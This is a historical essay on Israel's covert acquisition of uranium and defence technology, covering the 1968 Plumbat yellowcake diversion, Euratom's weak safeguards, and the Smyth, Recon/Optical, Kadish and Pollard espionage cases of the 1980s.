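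The most useful document would be that laboratory's report, which should give the date and place of each sample, the number of particles, and the proportions of all the uranium isotopes. Investigators could compare these with Portsmouth's production records and with the fuel legally exported to Israel. A result of 93 percent would leave the legal exports as a possible source, but a well-documented result of 97.7 percent from several places would make a diversion of American naval uranium very difficult to deny.

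Even that would not reveal who took it, how much they took or whether it left through Apollo. Some records that might have settled those questions were gone by 1965, so only Israeli files or a participant's account could settle them now.

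## Operation Plumbat and the 200 tons of yellowcake

Early on 17 November 1968 the freighter *Scheersberg A* left Antwerp for Genoa with 200 tons of yellowcake in 560 drums. It never reached Genoa, and on 2 December it docked empty at Iskenderun in Turkey. A small West German chemical firm had bought the cargo for $3.7 million, according to TIME's May 1977 investigation, *Uranium*. The ship's owner was a Liberian shell company whose president for more than a year was an Israeli agent. The agent reportedly told Norwegian police in 1973 that the ship had carried uranium to Israel. Israel denies any involvement, and no court has tested the evidence. Still, the case for an Israeli operation is much stronger here than at NUMEC, where most of the missing uranium may have been lost as waste.

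The Belgian seller received full payment. The operation deceived Euratom, the atomic energy community of six Western European states, which was supposed to track uranium within its territory. Belgium, West Germany and Italy, the three members involved, were friendly to Israel but had no defence treaty with it.

### Uranium from Argentina

Israel first looked for uranium at home. It surveyed the phosphate deposits of the Negev in 1949–50 and later built pilot plants to extract uranium from them, but found this too expensive. In June 1964 a French diplomat told a British colleague that France, which supplied the first fuel for Dimona, expected the spent fuel back and kept "meticulous" records of what went in and came out. The agreement did not forbid Israel to run the reactor on uranium from elsewhere, and the French records would not have covered plutonium made from that uranium. But the diplomat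 said France would treat another attempt to buy elsewhere as a breach and end its help. Israel therefore had reasons both to find another supplier and to hide the purchase.

In 1962 Argentina sold Israel ten tons of yellowcake and announced the sale, although Israel had asked it to keep it secret. The much larger sale of 1963 stayed out of the international press. Documents published by the National Security Archive show that Argentina authorised the sale of up to 100 tons at a minimum of $15 per kilogram. Israel could sign contracts over three years from January 1963 and had nine more months to take delivery. Argentina required Israel to use the uranium peacefully but did not ask for reports or inspections. Admiral Oscar Quihillalt, who ran Argentina's atomic commission, told American diplomats that safeguards on natural uranium were impractical and that other countries sold it without them.

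The deal gave Israel only a few years' supply of uranium, based on the Canadian analyst Koop's estimate of the reactor's needs. Alan Goodison of the British Foreign Office exaggerated the amount when he described it as "virtually unlimited supplies of uranium free of safeguards". Washington was still worried enough to press both governments. Quihillalt indicated in early 1965 that future sales would carry safeguards equivalent to the IAEA's. American scientists asked about the yellowcake when they visited Dimona in 1966, and their hosts said this was a matter for "higher officials". Foreign Minister Abba Eban promised to find out more, but no answer from him has surfaced in the archives.

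The delivery period for the Argentine uranium ended in autumn 1966. Any new contract with Argentina was likely to bring inspections, and the Americans were watching. Belgium was an obvious alternative. In January 1964, Jacques Martin, a nuclear expert at the French foreign ministry, had already named Belgium and Argentina as the places where Israel was most likely to look for uranium.

It is unclear how badly Israel needed more uranium by 1968. In June 1965 a British diplomat in Washington put its total purchases at 190 tons, roughly ten years' supply at Koop's rate. If it all arrived, Israel was building a stockpile while it could still get uranium without conditions. But the figure may include contracts that Argentina never filled, and the State Department complained that August about discrepancies in its own data on the shipments.

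TIME instead attributes the secrecy to the risk that an open purchase would lead the Soviet Union to supply nuclear arms to Arab states. Israeli leaders may have feared this, but the threat of French retaliation and American questions were more immediate reasons to use a false buyer.

### A soap company buys uranium

The yellowcake came from the Belgian Congo but was already in Belgium by the time of Plumbat. The mining company Union Minière had shipped it there when Belgium gave up the colony and kept it in a silo east of Antwerp. Pentz Gunter, a campaigner against nuclear power, names the mine as Shinkolobwe, which also supplied most of the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. Gunter describes Plumbat as smuggling uranium out of the Congo, although the uranium had already left. Union Minière's sister company, the Société Générale des Minerais (SGM), signed the sales contract, though writers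 often name Union Minière as the seller. SGM was having trouble finding buyers for the stock.

The buyer was Asmara Chemie, a Wiesbaden firm that mixed and packaged industrial soaps in a couple of cramped rooms. It had also begun selling creams and foams for removing chemical and radioactive contamination. Herbert Schulzen, one of its two partners, visited Israel in 1964 while recovering from surgery, and Israeli orders followed. After the 1967 war, Asmara sold the Israeli army 300 decontamination kits. British journalists who interviewed many of the participants in 1978 concluded that Israeli intelligence had cultivated Schulzen since his 1964 visit. The orders alone do not prove this, but a former Asmara salesman recalled that early in 1968 Schulzen boasted of his biggest deal yet with Israel. Schulzen said the deal was for urea, apparently a pun on *Uran*, the German word for uranium.

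Asmara, which had never bought uranium before, signed the contract for 200 tons on 29 March 1968. Schulzen told SGM that his firm was going into petrochemicals and needed uranium as a catalyst, which was technically plausible. The uranium would first need treatment, and Asmara said that Chimagar, a company in Casablanca, would do this. Chimagar specialised in processing seaweed, and one of its executives called the idea "laughable" when reporters asked about it in 1977.

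The larger problem with Chimagar was that it was in Morocco, outside the European Community, so the shipment needed a special export permit. Denis Dewez, the deputy head of SGM's uranium division, warned that getting one would be slow and difficult. In August 1968, Asmara replaced Chimagar with SAICA, a paint company in Milan. On paper, SAICA would mix the uranium with another substance included in the shipment and return it to Asmara in the same 560 drums.

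SAICA had never handled uranium either, but Schulzen had known its chairman, Francesco Sertorio, for about 20 years. Asmara paid SAICA $12,000 in advance for equipment. A few days after the ship sailed, Asmara telephoned to say the vessel had mysteriously disappeared and that SAICA could keep the money. "They chose us merely to get the uranium out of Antwerp into the Mediterranean," Sertorio told TIME. He said he had wondered about the deal at the time.

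SGM had checked mainly whether its customer, Asmara, could pay. Asmara said the money was already in a Zurich bank. The bank confirmed this, and SGM then checked the bank's own standing. When Dewez came to Wiesbaden for the final negotiations, Schulzen received him at home, in a house with a swimming pool and a three-car garage. If they had met at the office, Dewez would have seen that Asmara had no room for 200 tons of yellowcake.

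The price gives little reason to think that SGM knew the secret. It works out at $18.50 per kilogram, about a quarter more than the minimum Argentina had set five years earlier, which makes a bribe unlikely. SGM had unsold stock and a customer who could pay, so it had a commercial reason not to ask many questions.

### What Euratom checked

The Euratom treaty covered this kind of trade. According to EU Monitor, Article 79 requires operators to keep records that account for ores and other nuclear materials, including when materials like natural uranium are transported. But Euratom was weak in 1968, when its member governments were quarrelling and resisted the controls it tried to apply.

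Euratom's division of work also suited Asmara. The supply division in Brussels reviewed the contract, while the safeguards division, which had the inspectors, was moving to Luxembourg. Felix Oboussier, a lawyer without nuclear training, handled the file. He talked informally with Dewez in mid-October and asked for a letter from Asmara confirming the details. He also asked Euratom's technical staff whether uranium could serve as a catalyst, and learned that the Dutch government had recently acquired some for that purpose. Nobody looked into Asmara itself, and the deal received automatic approval on 30 October.

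The papers passed every check Oboussier made. The buyer and the processor were both companies inside the Community, and the stated use was feasible. The uranium would leave Community territory only at sea between Antwerp and Genoa, which Dewez did not consider an export. Asmara therefore did not have to request the permit that the Moroccan plan would have required.

All of these tests relied on documents, most of which came from Asmara. A visit to Wiesbaden, or a call to Milan to ask how a paint company planned to handle 200 tons of uranium, would probably have exposed the scheme. Euratom sent its routine query about whether the drums had arrived only after the voyage, too late to stop the scheme.

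### The voyage of the *Scheersberg A*

A Swiss lawyer set up the shell company, Biscayne Traders Shipping Corporation, through Liberia's office in Zurich on 20 August 1968, about when Asmara was changing the contract. Its first president was Burham Yarisal, a Turkish-born trader. On 27 September the company bought the *Scheersberg*, a German freighter, for $287,000, then renamed it the *Scheersberg A* and put it under the Liberian flag. In October the ship carried an ordinary cargo from Emden to Naples, which may have been a rehearsal.

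Yarisal paid off the crew in Rotterdam in mid-November, telling them he had sold the ship. The new crew was about half the normal size. Its captain, who called himself Peter Barrow, had also commanded the Naples run. At Antwerp, the loading manager noticed that Schulzen had turned up unannounced with a short, fat man in spectacles who counted the drums. Each drum held about 360 kg and was marked "plumbat", which suggested a compound of lead.

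When the ship reached Iskenderun 15 days later, Barrow told the port authorities that he had come from Naples. He and his men left the ship at Palermo soon afterwards. Members of the old crew, whom Yarisal rehired, checked the log to see where the ship had been and found the last two pages torn out.

According to the usual account, the *Scheersberg A* met an Israeli freighter between Cyprus and Turkey and transferred the drums at sea. The evidence is circumstantial. TIME mentions scars on the hull that might have come from the two ships scraping together, but a working freighter could have picked up such marks in many other ways. Paul Leventhal, the American who made the affair public in 1977, said only that people assumed the uranium had been unloaded in Israel.

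Biscayne sold the ship in January 1970 for about $235,000, which was $52,000 less than it had paid. That loss and SAICA's $12,000 put the cost of the cover at less than 2 percent of the uranium's price, excluding wages, fuel and whatever Schulzen and Yarisal received.

The ship apparently helped Israel again shortly before the sale. On Christmas morning 1969, Israeli crews sailed from Cherbourg in five gunboats that France was withholding under its arms embargo. TIME reported that the *Scheersberg A* almost certainly refuelled them in the Bay of Biscay, and shipping records place it near their route at the right time. This supports the Israeli connection independently of the uranium, because a ship that merely happened to lose a cargo in 1968 would be unlikely to take part in an Israeli naval operation a year later.

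### An inquiry without police powers

About two months after the ship sailed, Euratom sent SAICA a routine query asking whether the uranium had arrived. According to TIME, SAICA said no and Euratom began an inquiry. But the British journalists found that SAICA failed to answer letters, that officials blamed the Italian post, and that Euratom did not know for certain that the uranium was missing until seven months after the sailing. In both accounts, Euratom noticed the loss because the receiver had not confirmed delivery. By January the drums had probably been in Israel for weeks.

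Enrico Jacchia, the director of Euratom's safeguards division, then questioned Asmara. Schulzen replied that his firm had bought the uranium for a client, who had first wanted it sent to SAICA and then "decided differently". This contradicted the story that Asmara needed a catalyst for its own production. Jacchia asked who the client was, and a law firm in Bonn replied that this was a commercial secret protected by Euratom's own charter. Euratom could not search offices or compel anyone to testify, so Jacchia had to refer the matter to the police of West Germany, Belgium and Italy.

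Only the West German police seem to have tried hard to investigate. TIME reported that their investigation stopped abruptly and mysteriously soon after it began in 1969. Yet German police boarded the *Scheersberg A* when it next entered German waters, about a year after the uranium disappeared, and found that pages were missing from its log. Either the investigation lasted longer than TIME reported or someone revived it.

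At the end of 1969, the European Commission discussed the affair in secret, closed the file and decided not to announce the loss. An official later said publicity would have made the Community's security rules "look a little ridiculous". The AEC may have feared similar embarrassment over NUMEC, but the Commission had much less doubt about what had happened. Few officials who knew of the case doubted that Israel had the uranium.

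### The disclosure in 1977

Leventhal, a former lawyer for a US Senate committee, revealed the loss at a conference in Salzburg in April 1977, after a Euratom official had spoken incautiously about it. It had been kept secret for more than eight years. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Senate Committee May Probe Missing Cargo of Uranium* reports that, according to Leventhal, the ship turned up empty a few weeks after sailing, with a new name, registry and crew. In fact, the ship already had its new name and registry before it loaded the uranium.

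American officials played the matter down. An unnamed CIA official said the agency had known the ship vanished and "that was the end of it for us", because neither the ship nor the cargo was American. Because President Carter was about to ask Congress for tighter controls on nuclear exports, some people suspected a deliberate leak, which the White House denied. A US nuclear expert told TIME that yellowcake was "a very low level mineral, not bomb material". Yellowcake is not bomb material when it leaves the mill, but Israel had a reactor and a plant for turning it into bomb material.

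European politicians reacted more sharply. On 10 May, Guido Brunner replied for the Commission to a question from the European Parliament's Socialist Group (Brunner, 1977, *Statement by Dr. Guido Brunner, Member of the Commission*). In July, a British MP asked whether any other "fissile material" had gone missing in the Community (Hansard, 1977). The phrase overstated the loss, because the cargo was natural uranium.

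The most direct evidence against Israel came from Dan Aerbel, also known as Dan Ert. Norwegian police arrested him in July 1973 after an Israeli team in Lillehammer shot a Moroccan waiter they had mistaken for a leader of the Palestinian group Black September. Under questioning, Aerbel reportedly said, "I owned the Scheersberg A," and added that it had carried the uranium to Israel. Norway never published the confession. After 19 months in prison, Aerbel returned to Israel and denied having confessed.

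Aerbel had a motive to exaggerate, because he seems to have hoped that the Norwegians would free him if they believed he worked for the Israeli government. His knowledge was also limited, since he took over from Yarisal as Biscayne's president and may have learned of the uranium only second-hand. But company documents confirm that he held the post, and the loss of the cargo was still secret in 1973, so if the police record is genuine, he can't have got the story from a newspaper. His connection with the ship also supports TIME's conclusion that Biscayne was a front for Mossad. LAKAM may have helped, since its job was to obtain supplies for Dimona and, as Mattson notes, its operative Rafi Eitan had visited the Apollo plant two months before the sailing. However, Aerbel's reported statement does not establish that LAKAM was involved.

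Israel's atomic energy department denied any Israeli connection with the alleged disappearance. In October 1977, an Israeli embassy spokesman responded to a *Rolling Stone* article by saying that Israel had never stolen or secretly bought "enriched uranium" anywhere in the world. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Article Claiming Israel Stole Uranium Described As Baseless* (1977) reports this second denial, which does not cover Plumbat because yellowcake is not enriched.

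### How much plutonium the cargo could yield

Koop's 1964 figures for Dimona, published by the National Security Archive, allow a rough estimate. They give 16 to 20 tons of uranium a year for one or two bombs. The calculation below assumes that the cargo was 200 metric tons of pure uranium oxide (U₃O₈), which is 84.8 percent uranium by weight, and that each bomb needs 8 kg of plutonium, the IAEA's planning figure.

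| Step | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium in the cargo | 170 tons | 170 tons |
| Uranium used per year | 20 tons | 16 tons |
| Years of operation | 8.5 | 10.6 |
| Bombs per year | 1 | 2 |
| Bombs from the whole cargo | 8 | 21 |
| Plutonium at 8 kg per bomb | 68 kg | 170 kg |

The estimate assumes that the whole cargo reached Dimona, none of it was lost in purification or fuel-making, and the reprocessing plant recovered all the plutonium. Real losses would lower the result. However, the title of Brunner's statement refers to 200 tonnes of natural uranium. If that meant the uranium content rather than the weight of the oxide, the range would rise to 80 to 200 kg. By the IAEA's significant quantity for natural uranium, 10 tonnes, 170 tons would be enough for about 17 bombs, which is within the range in the table.

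Koop's figures are the weakest part of the calculation. He relied partly on aerial photographs, he was writing soon after the reactor started up, and his higher production rate required Israel to run it at increased power. Israel has not published operating data that would allow a better estimate. The number of bombs also depends on their design. If each contained 4 kg of plutonium, the US Department of Energy's planning figure, the same 68 to 170 kg would be enough for 17 to 42 bombs.

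The uranium from Antwerp would have let Dimona keep producing plutonium for roughly another decade without seeking French permission, accepting Argentine conditions or answering American questions. The cargo did not give Israel its first bomb. If Cohen and Burr are right, Israel had assembled two or three devices by June 1967, well before the *Scheersberg A* sailed.

### Whether this was theft

SGM sold the uranium willingly and received $3.7 million, and SAICA kept $12,000 for work it never did. Asmara owned the drums when they left Antwerp, so the uranium was not stolen from SGM. Nobody seized the ship either, although Leventhal spoke of "hijacked" uranium.

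Diversion is a better word, because the Euratom treaty obliges the Commission to ensure that nuclear materials are not diverted from the uses their owners declare, and Asmara declared a use it evidently never intended. Its false statements denied the Commission the chance to refuse an export or to allow one only if inspectors could follow the uranium. Israel had valued the same freedom from inspection in its Argentine purchase, though Argentina had given up oversight knowingly.

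That description would need revision if a member government knew about the deception. Unnamed sources told TIME that Chancellor Kurt-Georg Kiesinger's government had assured Israel it could disguise the purchase as a private West German transaction. In return, they said, Israel promised access to an advanced process for separating uranium isotopes. Officials in Bonn would neither confirm nor deny this.

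A few facts make some West German involvement believable. Two West German firms had bought the six tons of Argentine yellowcake that reached Israel after 1960, and by 1964 Britain was asking whether other Argentine uranium might be taking the same route. Schulzen told TIME he could not comment because "secret service agencies" were involved, but he did not say which country's, and he could have meant only Israeli agencies.

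The alleged bargain is harder to believe. Israel made its first weapons from plutonium, which would be an odd choice if it had an advanced way of enriching uranium. The plan also did not need Bonn's consent, because Euratom approved the contract and Asmara could tell the West German authorities the same story it told everyone else. If the government had promised to protect the operation, it is strange that its police boarded the ship a year later. Officials in Bonn may have preferred not to pursue the case once they suspected Israel, which would explain a half-hearted investigation even if there was no prior agreement.

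### Changes in European safeguards

Euratom's rules in 1968 came from two 1959 regulations. The Commission supplemented them in October 1976, seven years after it learned of the loss and six months before the public did. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (Euratom) No 3227/76* (1976) included specific provisions on records for ores. Its preamble bases the new procedures on an agreement that Euratom and seven of its member states signed with the IAEA in 1973 under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the reform should not be credited mainly to Plumbat.

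The agreement took effect in February 1977 and brought IAEA inspectors into the Community's states without nuclear weapons, which Euratom alone had policed in 1968. When allegations arose in 1988 about the West German firm Transnuklear and the Belgian nuclear centre at Mol, Euratom and IAEA officials checked the material together, a British minister told parliament (Hansard, *Nuclear Safeguards*).

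The Commission replaced the 1976 regulation in 2005, and its draft of a further revision (European Commission, 2023) included forms for ore producers, for changes in a plant's inventory and for advance notice of exports and shipments. Asmara could have filed a false advance notice as easily as it wrote a false letter. The inventory reports are harder to get around, because the shipper and the receiver each report the same material, and a shipment without a matching receipt stands out. To hide the diversion, SAICA would have had to report 560 drums that it did not have and keep accounting for them to inspectors.

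## Israeli collection in the United States after NUMEC

By the 1980s the United States had replaced France as Israel's main arms supplier. The two countries had no defence treaty, but they had formalised their strategic cooperation by 1983, and American aid paid for much of the equipment Israel bought. Israeli purchasing officers and science attachés therefore dealt routinely with American factories and engineers. They also collected things that the United States had not agreed to sell or share.

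Clarke (1998), in *Israel's Economic Espionage in the United States*, writes that the United States and Israel agreed in 1951 not to spy on each other. Neither kept strictly to the agreement. Clarke, a sharp critic of Israel, found little evidence of American economic espionage in Israel, but he notes that a former chairman of the Senate intelligence committee angered officials in 1987 by revealing that the CIA had recruited an Israeli officer.

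Four cases from the 1980s have left court records or official reports.

| Case | Access | Material | Time before discovery | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richard Kelly Smyth | Bought parts as an American firm | About 800 krytrons | Up to a few years; indicted May 1985 | Guilty plea; 40 months in prison and a $20,000 fine, April 2002 |
| Recon/Optical | Visiting rights under a contract | Reportedly 50,000 pages on aerial cameras | At least a year | Reported arbitration award of $3 million |
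| Ben-Ami Kadish | Borrowed from an arsenal's library | Classified weapons documents | Began about 1979; charged April 2008 | Guilty plea; $50,000 fine, May 2009 |
| Jonathan Pollard | Navy intelligence clearance | About 800 documents and 1,500 intelligence summaries | 17 months | Guilty plea; life sentence, March 1987 |

### Krytrons from California

A krytron is a tube about two inches long that can release a strong pulse of current at a precisely chosen moment. An implosion bomb compresses its plutonium with explosives that must go off almost simultaneously, so its firing circuit needs a switch of this kind. Krytrons also have ordinary uses, such as in photocopiers.

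Smyth, an engineer, ran a small company in Orange County called Milco International. As an American firm, Milco could buy krytrons from their manufacturer, EG&G, but it needed State Department approval to export any. In the early 1980s Smyth shipped about 800 without approval to Heli Trading, an Israeli company owned by Arnon Milchan, an arms trader who later produced Hollywood films. The 30-count indictment accused Smyth of preparing false export papers and valued the krytrons at about $60,000, according to Deseret News' *Fugitive faces charges over illegal export* (2001). That is roughly $75 each, so Israel's only obstacle was the export licence.

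According to UPI's *U.S. man admits nuke-linked sale to Israel* (2001), Israel's government replied that it had bought the devices from Heli for conventional research and had not known about the American restrictions. Milchan denied involvement in the deal, but he told CBS around 2000 that he had let the Israeli government use his company for trade with the United States.

The claim of ignorance is hard to believe. A prosecutor told the court that American officials had refused Smyth a permit to ship krytrons to Israel in the mid-1970s, and an intended customer would normally hear about such a refusal. A heavily redacted interview memo that the FBI (2012) released to Grant Smith is more damaging. The interviewee's name is redacted, but his indictment, flight and arrest match Smyth's. According to the memo, Heli bought the krytrons for Israel's defence ministry with the ministry's money. The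 memo also says that somebody asked the interviewee to send krytrons "as before". This meant using a general Commerce Department licence, which required no certificate naming the final user, so whoever asked knew something about American export rules.

Agents conducted the interview in April 2002, less than two weeks before Smyth's sentencing. His plea agreement obliged him to answer questions, and he could expect to benefit from seeming to have acted for someone else, so his account calls for some caution. But the defence ministry did receive the krytrons. It returned about 500 of the 810 in the indictment and had presumably used the other 310 or so.

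The krytrons are unlikely to have given Israel anything essential. Clarke lists krytrons among the "crucial roadblocks" that espionage helped Israel's nuclear scientists to pass, but the only shipment in Smyth's plea dates from 1982. If Cohen and Burr are right, Israel had assembled its first nuclear devices 15 years earlier. The krytrons might have gone into newer or more reliable weapons, but there is no public evidence that they did.

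American controls were also less consistent than the indictment suggests. Richard Sale and Geoffrey Aronson, in an article for MERIP, a research group on the Middle East, report that krytrons dropped off the list of controlled arms in December 1984. For the next nine months almost anyone could export them, and even EG&G did not notice the change until the following summer. Smyth was indicted in the middle of this period, for shipments he had made while the licence requirement was in force. A senior Pentagon official in charge of technology exports called krytrons "a trivial technology at this point", although he wanted to keep the stricter rules. The government restored the requirement in 1986.

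Smyth disappeared in August 1985, shortly before he was due in court, and forfeited $100,000 in bail. He settled in Málaga, where he used his real name and became vice president of the American Club. While he was missing, some American intelligence officials told Sale and Aronson that Israel could not have risked letting him testify and that he was probably dead. Others thought he was in Israel, secretly working for the United States. Spanish police arrested him in July 2001 after he opened a bank account and the bank made a routine check with Interpol.

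That mistake is a reason to treat the article's other anonymous claims with care. One source thought that guidance technology from Smyth's earlier job at North American Rockwell had ended up in Israel's Kfir fighter. Another valued what Smyth had passed to Israel at hundreds of millions of dollars. Sale and Aronson also report that in 1972 a Rockwell executive saw papers on Smyth's desk for a shipment of rocket-fuel binder to Israel. That claim has since gained some support from the FBI memo, which mentions orders of propellant chemicals for Israel's missile programme.

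In December 2001 Smyth pleaded guilty to one count of illegal export and one of making a false statement. His lawyer said Smyth had not known that krytrons could trigger nuclear weapons and asked for a ten-month sentence, while prosecutors asked for five years. The judge sentenced him to 40 months but let him apply for parole immediately, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Engineer Sentenced in Nuclear Trigger Case*. He was 72 and had suffered two strokes in jail.

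Israel had done little for him. According to the FBI memo, the defence ministry declined to help him after the indictment because it was discussing the krytrons with American officials.

### The camera contract in Illinois

Recon/Optical, a firm in Barrington, Illinois, made aerial surveillance equipment for the Pentagon and American intelligence agencies. In October 1984 it agreed to develop a reconnaissance camera system for Israel's air force. The Israeli defence ministry's purchasing mission in New York ordered the system, and the US government paid for the whole project through its military aid programme.

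By mid-1985 it was clear that the camera could not meet its specifications for aircraft speed and altitude, and each side blamed the other. Recon spent millions of dollars on changes that Israel said it had never ordered. In May 1986 Recon took the dispute to arbitration and stopped work. Israel then moved to recover $21.5 million, the total it had paid, by drawing on a bank guarantee that Recon had provided.

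According to Clarke, Recon's guards caught three Israeli air force officers in 1986 taking some 50,000 pages of technical documents. The contract gave the officers the right to visit the plant, and they had been passing papers to a competing Israeli firm, El-Op, for at least a year. Israeli embassy spokesman Asher Naim called the affair "only an argument between a supplier and an orderer" in JTA's *Israeli official denies Israel tried to gain secret technological information*.

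Naim's description fits the dispute over specifications and payment. A customer for a custom camera also needs some technical data, and Recon had a financial motive to portray Israel badly. But the payment dispute cannot explain why El-Op received the documents, if it did.

Recon asked the courts to stop Israel from collecting the $21.5 million and lost. The Second Circuit remarked in its appeal judgment, *Recon/optical, Inc., Plaintiff-appellant, v. Government of Israel, Defendant-appellee* (1987), that there was no evidence of bad faith by Israel. The judges were considering whether Israel had caused Recon to default in order to collect the guarantee. They did not discuss the alleged theft, so the remark does not clear the officers.

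According to Clarke, the arbitrators eventually found Israel's acts "perfidious" and awarded Recon $3 million, less than a seventh of what Israel had tried to recover. He does not date the award and relies on secondary accounts of it, including a book on economic espionage by the journalist John Fialka. If his account is correct, the decision is the closest thing to a legal finding of theft in this case.

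Clarke adds that Recon barely escaped bankruptcy. The loss of its designs may have contributed, but the unpaid changes and a guarantee worth $33 million would have too. He also writes that the stolen optics apparently provided critical parts of Ofek-3, an Israeli reconnaissance satellite. His source is a book published in 1992, three years before the satellite went into orbit, so it might have described plans for the satellite but not what it eventually carried.

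The purchasing mission had unusually good opportunities to learn about new technology. It employed about 200 people and posted liaison officers to many American defence plants. Israel paid its American suppliers through the mission and then claimed the money back from the US Treasury, whereas Washington paid other aid recipients' suppliers directly. American officials therefore saw less of what the mission was doing.

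An unnamed defence official told Clarke that in the early 1980s guards caught Israelis taking classified F-16 blueprints out of a General Dynamics plant in Texas, after which the Israelis had to work in a separate building outside. Clarke also describes the case of NAPCO, a Connecticut firm that pleaded guilty to illegally exporting a process for chrome-plating the inside of tank barrels and paid a $750,000 fine. American aid had paid for the Israeli plant that would use the process. Prosecutors charged no Israelis in the case.

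When the Justice Department wanted to act against some of the mission's staff, Israel asked for limited diplomatic immunity for most of its professionals there, which the State Department granted in 1988. The United States thus chose to give them much of the diplomatic protection that had prevented the Swiss from prosecuting the military attaché in the Mirage case.

### Library loans from a New Jersey arsenal

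Ben-Ami Kadish, an American citizen, worked as a mechanical engineer at the US Army's Picatinny Arsenal in New Jersey. From about 1979 to 1985, he borrowed classified documents from the arsenal's library and took them home, where an Israeli official photographed them in the basement. Kadish could then return the originals to the library.

The official was Yossi Yagur, consul for science affairs in New York. Yagur told Kadish which documents to bring, according to the criminal complaint summarised in the Department of Justice's *Man Arrested for Disclosing National Defense Information to Israel* (2008). One contained information about nuclear weapons, another described a modified F-15 that the United States had sold to another country, and a third was about the Patriot air defence missile.

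The F-15 document was marked closed to all foreigners. Apart from Israel, the F-15's foreign buyers at the time were Japan and Saudi Arabia, and Israel had a much stronger reason to study the Saudi version. If the document covered that version, it was valuable as information about a possible enemy as well as a source of technology. The Patriot document looks more like technical collection, since the missile was a major American system that Israel did not yet have.

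The complaint does not explain how investigators came to suspect Kadish. Yagur fled the United States in November 1985, when the FBI caught Pollard, whom he was also handling. His departure probably ended Kadish's espionage. Kadish stayed in touch with Yagur and visited him in Israel in 2004.

On 20 March 2008, according to the complaint, Yagur telephoned Kadish and told him to lie to investigators. The next day Kadish told the FBI that the call had not happened. Prosecutors knew what the two men had said, so the FBI was probably listening to the call. It arrested Kadish a month later on four counts, including conspiracy to disclose defence documents and to make a false statement.

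He eventually pleaded guilty to one lesser charge, conspiring to act as an unregistered Israeli agent, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Army Employee Pleads Guilty to Acting as Israeli Agent* (2008). The plea establishes that he gave Yagur classified documents, including some on missile defence. The details about nuclear weapons and the F-15 come from the complaint and were never tested at trial.

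At his sentencing on 29 May 2009, Kadish, then 85, told the court he had thought he was "helping the state of Israel without harming the United States", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Ben Ami Kadish gets 50K fine*. Judge William Pauley said the offence was grave and had gone on for years, but thought prison would serve no purpose given Kadish's age, his health and the reduced charge. Pauley fined him $50,000. Kadish, who owned nearly $1 million in securities, said "No problem." He also wanted investigators to return some stamps that Yagur had given him.

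Pauley asked why the government had taken 23 years to bring charges. Prosecutors answered that the FBI had needed that long to gather enough evidence. This answer is weak, because American investigators had known about Yagur since the Pollard case. An obvious next step was to look for other people he had met and check what they had borrowed. Either nobody did this thoroughly or the records were not good enough.

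### Pollard and the end of LAKAM

Pollard, a civilian analyst at a US Navy counterterrorism centre, offered his services in mid-1984 to Aviem Sella, an Israeli air force colonel studying in New York. Yagur soon took over as his handler. Rafi Eitan, who had visited the NUMEC plant in 1968, oversaw the operation. He headed LAKAM and also advised the prime minister on terrorism.

Much of the intelligence Israel wanted was technical. The CIA's *The Jonathan Jay Pollard Espionage Case* (1987), a damage assessment based largely on Pollard's own statements, which were checked with polygraph tests, lists the priorities Yagur gave him. Arab and Pakistani nuclear programmes came first, followed by chemical, biological and other unusual Arab weapons, and then Soviet air defences, aircraft and missiles. Israel expected Arab forces to use the Soviet equipment against it. Pollard supplied material on the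 MiG-29 fighter, for example.

The CIA concluded that the Israelis had "never expressed interest in US military activities, plans, capabilities, or equipment". This may fairly describe what they asked Pollard for, with one partial exception. They requested a National Security Agency manual on radio signals at least twice, and used it to help monitor Soviet advisers in Syria (Richelson, *The Jonathan Pollard Spy Case*, 2012).

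The CIA's assessment does not describe LAKAM fairly. If the Kadish complaint is accurate, Yagur was photographing documents on the F-15 and the Patriot in New Jersey during the years the assessment covers, and an agency that relied on it would have wrongly concluded that Israel was leaving American weapons alone. The CIA wrote the assessment two decades before anyone charged Kadish, and Pollard probably did not know about him.

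Pollard was discovered because he collected so much material. In January 1985 he carried five suitcases of documents out of his building, and a guard who was told they were for a project elsewhere let him prop the door open. His job covered North America and the Caribbean, but by autumn his supervisor had noticed how much he was reading about the Middle East. On 25 October a colleague saw him apparently taking classified papers out. The FBI arrested him on 21 November, after the Israeli embassy turned him away.

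Eitan had repeatedly assured Pollard that the United States would do nothing drastic if it caught him. Other cases gave some reason to believe this, but Pollard pleaded guilty in 1986 and received a life sentence on 4 March 1987. The D.C. Circuit's *United States of America v. Jonathan Jay Pollard, Appellant* (1992) records his argument that he had done little damage because the secrets had gone to a close ally. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger called the damage "substantial and irrevocable".

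Israel's friendship with the United States reduced some kinds of harm from the spying but created others. The United States normally traded intelligence with Israel, and it lost bargaining power once Israel already had the material. Israel could also use the documents to work out how the United States was spying on it. Officials feared, too, that a Soviet agent in Israel might pass the documents to Moscow.

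Israel's government apologised in December 1985 and promised to disband the unit responsible if the allegations proved true. Most accounts date the closure of LAKAM to 1986. Israel officially maintained that Pollard's handlers had acted without permission. Two Israeli inquiries found that Eitan and Sella had exceeded their authority, according to the Center for Israel Education. Both also criticised the government for errors of judgment. The CIA considered the official inquiry "legally toothless".

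The claim that this was a rogue operation is only partly credible. Ministers may not have known that an American spy was supplying the documents. But Eitan ran an official unit, Israeli diplomats worked on the operation, and according to Pollard, Yagur told him that "the highest levels" of the government knew and appreciated some of his material. After the scandal, Israel appointed Sella to command a major air base, though he gave up the post under American pressure. In 1998, while trying to win Pollard's release, Israel publicly acknowledged him as a LAKAM agent.

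### Complaints and denials since Pollard

After LAKAM closed, Israel kept its purchasing mission and attachés, and it still needed technology. Clarke names Mossad and Malmab, a security department in Israel's defence ministry, among the bodies that apparently continued economic espionage. In 1996 the CIA publicly listed Israel and France among the countries extensively engaged in it. The GAO reported the same year that one unnamed country, which Clarke identifies as Israel, conducted "the most aggressive espionage operations against the United States of any ally". That country's targets included gun barrels for artillery, coatings for missile warheads and aircraft electronics.

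In another warning from this period, a Defense Department security agency wrote in a profile of Israel that "strong ethnic ties" in the United States helped Israeli collection. After protests, the department replied that Jewish Americans were not necessarily more susceptible to foreign recruitment than anyone else. Religion is a poor way to look for spies, because although Pollard and Kadish said they wanted to help Israel, so did Frauenknecht, who was not Jewish.

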